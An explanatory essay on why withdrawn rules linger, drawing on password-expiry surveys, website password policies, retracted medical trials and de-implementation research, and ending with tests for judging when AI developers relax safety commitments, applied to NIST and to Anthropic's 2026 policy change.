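After a publisher withdraws a rule, the people who follow it still have to hear about the decision, accept it and change what they do. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) dropped its advice to change passwords regularly at the start of 2020. Three years later, 45% of the companies in a survey of BSI newsletter readers still required employees to change them regularly.

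### Why old rules stay in use

Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies*, compared that survey with three earlier ones. When they asked people to describe their company's password policy, 72% mentioned regular changes in 2019 and 35% did in 2023. The 45% comes from a direct question that the team added in 2023, so the 35% is the figure to compare with 2019. If companies dropped the rule at a constant rate over the three years after the BSI's decision, that rate was

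−ln(35/72) / 3 ≈ 0.24

a year, and half of the remaining companies would drop it about every three years. Different companies answered each time, and readers of a security newsletter probably follow new advice more closely than most, so the typical company may be slower.

In 2023, 36 people explained why their company kept the rule. Seventeen thought it improved security. Others said it was required by the chief executive or internal policy (four cases), customers (three) or official requirements (five). One company was trying to abandon the rule, but "the auditor still has to be convinced".

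Some of these companies were following the BSI's current advice, which is to look for signs of stolen passwords, such as simultaneous logins from different places, and to consider regular password changes only if they can't do this. Of the 66 people who answered a question about such checks, 25 said their company had none, often because it lacked the time, money or staff.

Eight months after the BSI changed its advice, a quarter of those surveyed didn't know about the change, although they subscribed to the BSI's newsletter. The old advice also keeps reappearing. Ruhr University Bochum's *Why the "Change Your Password Day" is Outdated* (2025) criticizes media outlets for still urging people to change their passwords every 1 February.

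Official requirements can keep a rule in use for longer. Companies that handle payment cards must follow an industry security standard, PCI DSS. Its previous version required new passwords every 90 days, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Goodbye PCI DSS 3.2.1, Hello PCI DSS 4.0*. The PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes the standard, explains on its questions page that version 4 keeps the 90-day rule only where a password is the sole proof of identity. Even then, a company can instead analyse its accounts continuously and adjust access in real time.

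Cybersecurity rules that the European Union adopted in October 2024 require cloud providers and other digital companies to change login credentials "at predefined intervals". The rules don't specify an interval, so a company could choose a long one. But they put back into law a practice that the British government had advised against nine years earlier.

Websites have been slow to drop other password rules too. Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan (2022), in *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices*, examined 120 of the most popular sites and found that only 13% followed all the relevant advice from researchers. According to Princeton University's summary of the study (2022), 54 sites (45%) still required particular kinds of character, such as digits or symbols, a requirement that NIST had advised against in 2017. The sites had also been slow to adopt newer advice to block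 common passwords, and 71 accepted all 40 that the team tried. The study did not cover password expiry.

A larger survey, *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale* (2023), used automated account creation to examine more than 20,000 sites. Help Net Security's *Many popular websites still cling to password creation policies from 1985* reports that 88% of them accepted passwords known to have leaked and 12% accepted a single character. The 1985 rules required at least four characters, so that 12% had weaker policies than the headline suggests.

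Some people who grade websites also use the old advice. TechRadar's *Can't think of a good password for every account?* reports that only 1% of sites surveyed by NordPass, which sells a password manager, met "best-practice expectations". Those expectations included a mix of character types, so a site that followed NIST's current rules would have failed.

### When other people pay for a rule

A burdensome rule can last longer if the organisation that imposes it doesn't bear the cost. Florêncio and Herley (2010), in *Where Do Security Policies Come From?*, compared the password rules of 75 American websites. They scored each site by the weakest password it allowed:

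strength in bits = minimum length × log₂(number of possible characters)

A site that accepts six digits scores 6 × log₂ 10, or 19.9 bits. One that requires eight characters, including uppercase letters, lowercase letters and digits, scores 8 × log₂ 62, or 47.6 bits. The median score was 19.9 bits for commercial sites, 43.7 for universities and 47.6 for government sites.

Florêncio and Herley found that sites with more users, money or attacks did not tend to have stricter rules, contrary to what they had expected. Fraudsters imitated PayPal more than any other site on the list, yet its rules scored only 26.6 bits. Competition predicted strictness much better, with a median of 19.9 bits where users could choose another site and 41.5 where they couldn't.

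The study's explanation is that an online shop loses sales when customers forget their passwords, so somebody in the company argues against strict rules. A university's students can't take their accounts elsewhere, and the time they waste costs the university little. The study lists a fixed password lifetime for 14 sites, all of which belonged to universities or government agencies.

Other differences between the sites could explain part of the pattern. Florêncio and Herley note that universities and government agencies may have been under more pressure to follow official guidelines. But Mayer, Kirchner and Volkamer (2017), in *A Second Look at Password Composition Policies in the Wild*, repeated the study in 2016 and found that sites whose users had a choice still had looser rules, both in the US and in Germany. Of the 70 American sites they could recheck, 37 had become stricter and only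 eight had become looser. Some of this tightening may have been an improvement, because the strictness score rises with longer passwords, which NIST favours, as well as with compulsory symbols.

A publisher deciding whether to keep a rule should ask the people who have to follow it, because the security staff who enforce it may never notice the burden it creates.

### Retracted trials in medical guidelines

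Medical journals formally withdraw research by retracting the paper and publishing a notice. In the VITALITY study, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had included data from them. Of these reviews, 324 (38%) were published after at least one of those trials had been retracted.

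The team then recalculated 3,902 of the reviews' pooled results without the retracted trials. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of them, and statistical significance changed in 16.0%. In 68 reviews, at least one result changed enough that it would largely alter the conclusion. The team found 157 guideline documents that used evidence from those 68 reviews. Of these, 89 were clinical practice guidelines, and most of the others were consensus or position statements.

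The advice in the 157 documents may still be sound. A 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery used a review that compared two drugs, droperidol and granisetron. The result of that comparison changed direction without the retracted trials, but the guideline didn't use it. The guideline did state that "valid meta-analyses" had established the safety of anti-nausea drugs. All eight trials behind the review's result on dizziness from droperidol have since been retracted, which leaves no evidence on that point. Xu and colleagues did not work out how many recommendations would change.

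Many reviewers could not have known about the problem, because half of the retractions came more than 21 months after the trial was published. But the 324 later reviews show that a notice on the original paper isn't enough. Someone also has to tell the people who have already used the paper, and new users have to check whether it has been retracted.

### What helps clinicians stop

*Effectiveness of de-implementation of low-value healthcare practices* (Kien, Daxenbichler and colleagues, 2024) combined 46 systematic reviews of attempts to reduce unnecessary drugs, tests and procedures. Changing how work is organised and getting colleagues to agree on a new approach were among the most reliable methods. For example, giving patients with a respiratory infection a prescription to use only if they didn't recover greatly reduced antibiotic use compared with prescribing the drugs immediately.

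Training was the most common method, used in 41 of the 46 reviews, but its results varied. In one review of CT scans in emergency departments, changes to workflow or equipment produced a statistically significant reduction in 25 of 30 studies, compared with five of 14 for training. In a review of laboratory tests, though, training worked about as often as changes to workflow (65% and 67% of studies). Counting significant results is a crude measure, because a small study that missed a benefit counts as a failure.

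The evidence is weaker on whether the changes last. Only six of the reviews reported results after more than a year, and Kien and colleagues had low confidence in 22 of the 46. A hospital that cuts unnecessary tests for six months may still start ordering them again.

Making the replacement easy also helps. Gerlitz and colleagues describe the spread of HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. In 2015, when a web standards group encouraged sites to adopt it, about 32% of the pages that Firefox users visited supported it. A service that issued the necessary certificates for free started around that time. By 2022, nearly 80% of web servers supported HTTPS. The two measures differ, but the growth was clearly large. By contrast, MD5, an old method of scrambling passwords, still protected about 30% of the password collections leaked in 2021 and 2022, although researchers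 had shown in 2008 that it was broken.

### Four steps for withdrawing a rule

A publisher can use these findings to plan a withdrawal.

1. Mark the old text as withdrawn. Put the date, the reason and a link to the new advice at the top of the old document, and keep the text available so that readers can see what changed.
2. List the documents that copied the rule, including contracts, audit checklists, software settings and laws, and ask their owners to update them. The publisher can't force them to, but a public list gives a security manager something to show an auditor.
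3. Say what to stop doing and what to do instead. "Regular password changes are no longer necessary" lets a cautious company carry on. "Turn off scheduled password changes once you can detect stolen passwords" tells it what to do and in which order.
4. Check practice after a set time, and ask directly about the old rule. In the German survey, ten percentage points' worth of companies had left expiry out when describing their own policies.

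The German figures can help a publisher of similar advice decide when to do the first check. If 72% of companies follow the old rule and drop it at a rate of 0.24 a year, about 57% will still follow it after one year and 45% after two. With 80 companies in each survey, the 15-point fall after one year would be barely distinguishable from chance, but the 27-point fall after two would be clear. The publisher could therefore survey companies after two years, or survey more companies sooner. Two years is too long to wait if the practice is dangerous, so the publisher would then need faster information, such as software records.

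### When "the evidence has changed" is an excuse

A university can keep a useless password rule for years because the burden falls on its students. An AI developer has the opposite incentive. Its safeguards use its own computing power and staff and delay its releases, while most of the harm from a missing safeguard would fall on other people. It is therefore more likely to drop a useful rule too early, and it can cite new evidence as a respectable reason for doing so.

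The main argument for commitments that are hard to change is that a company can decide calmly what precautions a dangerous model would require before it has one to sell. Once the model exists, the company can easily see what it loses by waiting, but it can't see the benefit unless something goes wrong. A firm promise can also influence other developers, who may be more willing to hold back if they trust their rivals to do the same.

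A company can also search for the evidence it wants. Suppose a safeguard works, and each study of it has a 10% chance of wrongly suggesting that it doesn't. If the company commissions five independent studies, the chance that at least one gives the convenient answer is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

Outsiders who see only that study will think the evidence has changed.

The argument for prompt correction is that bad rules do harm while they remain in force. Early in the pandemic, every week of advice against steroids for severe COVID-19 probably led to more deaths. A rule that nobody can follow, such as Anthropic's old requirement to detect dangerous abilities a fixed distance in advance, gives little protection, and staff may learn from it that they can ignore other rules. If developers believe they can never relax a promise, they will probably make vaguer promises.

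How quickly an AI developer should withdraw a safety rule depends on which mistake is harder to undo. Keeping an unnecessary safeguard for three more months costs the developer money and may delay useful products, but removing a necessary one could allow a catastrophe. This favours a waiting period before relaxing a rule against severe harm, with an exception if the rule itself is causing serious harm. The developer can still correct its rules even if it makes the procedure for changing them hard to alter.

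### Four tests for a change

Four questions help to separate a correction from a weakening:

- Has the publisher released the new evidence, including results that point the other way?
- Would that evidence have counted under criteria set before anyone knew the result?
- Did someone independent of the publisher review it before the change took effect?
- Could the same inquiry have led to a stricter rule if the results had been different?

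The table applies them to NIST's rejection of password expiry and to Anthropic's February 2026 decision to withdraw its unconditional promise to hold back dangerous models.

| Test | NIST and password expiry | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence | Yes, including the North Carolina study of real passwords | No; Anthropic published its reasons, but they rested on a forecast about competition |
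| Earlier criteria | Yes; the 1985 rule stated that it depended on new passwords being independent of old ones | Partly; earlier versions warned of such a change, but the situation Anthropic feared had not arisen |
| Independent review | Yes; outside researchers did the work, and the British government had already reached the same conclusion | GovAI's researchers assessed the new policy after its release |
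| Could have led to a stricter rule | Yes; if attackers had rarely guessed the new passwords, the case for expiry would have been stronger | Doubtful; the argument about less careful rivals mainly supports a looser promise |

NIST's change passes all four tests. The original rule would have failed the first one, because nobody had measured whether people chose independent passwords. Publishers should therefore apply the tests when they tighten rules as well as when they relax them.

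A sound correction can weaken security if people adopt only half of it. The BSI told companies to replace regular password changes with checks for stolen passwords. Gerlitz and colleagues found no statistically significant link between having such checks and ending regular changes, so some companies may have dropped the changes without adding the checks. The survey covered only 80 companies, however, and could have missed a real link.

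Anthropic's change looks like a weakening under these tests, which is consistent with the company's own account. It had concluded that it might not be able to maintain strict safeguards alone, not that they were unnecessary. Whether the decision was right depends on what rivals would do, which can't be determined from evidence about how well the safeguards work.
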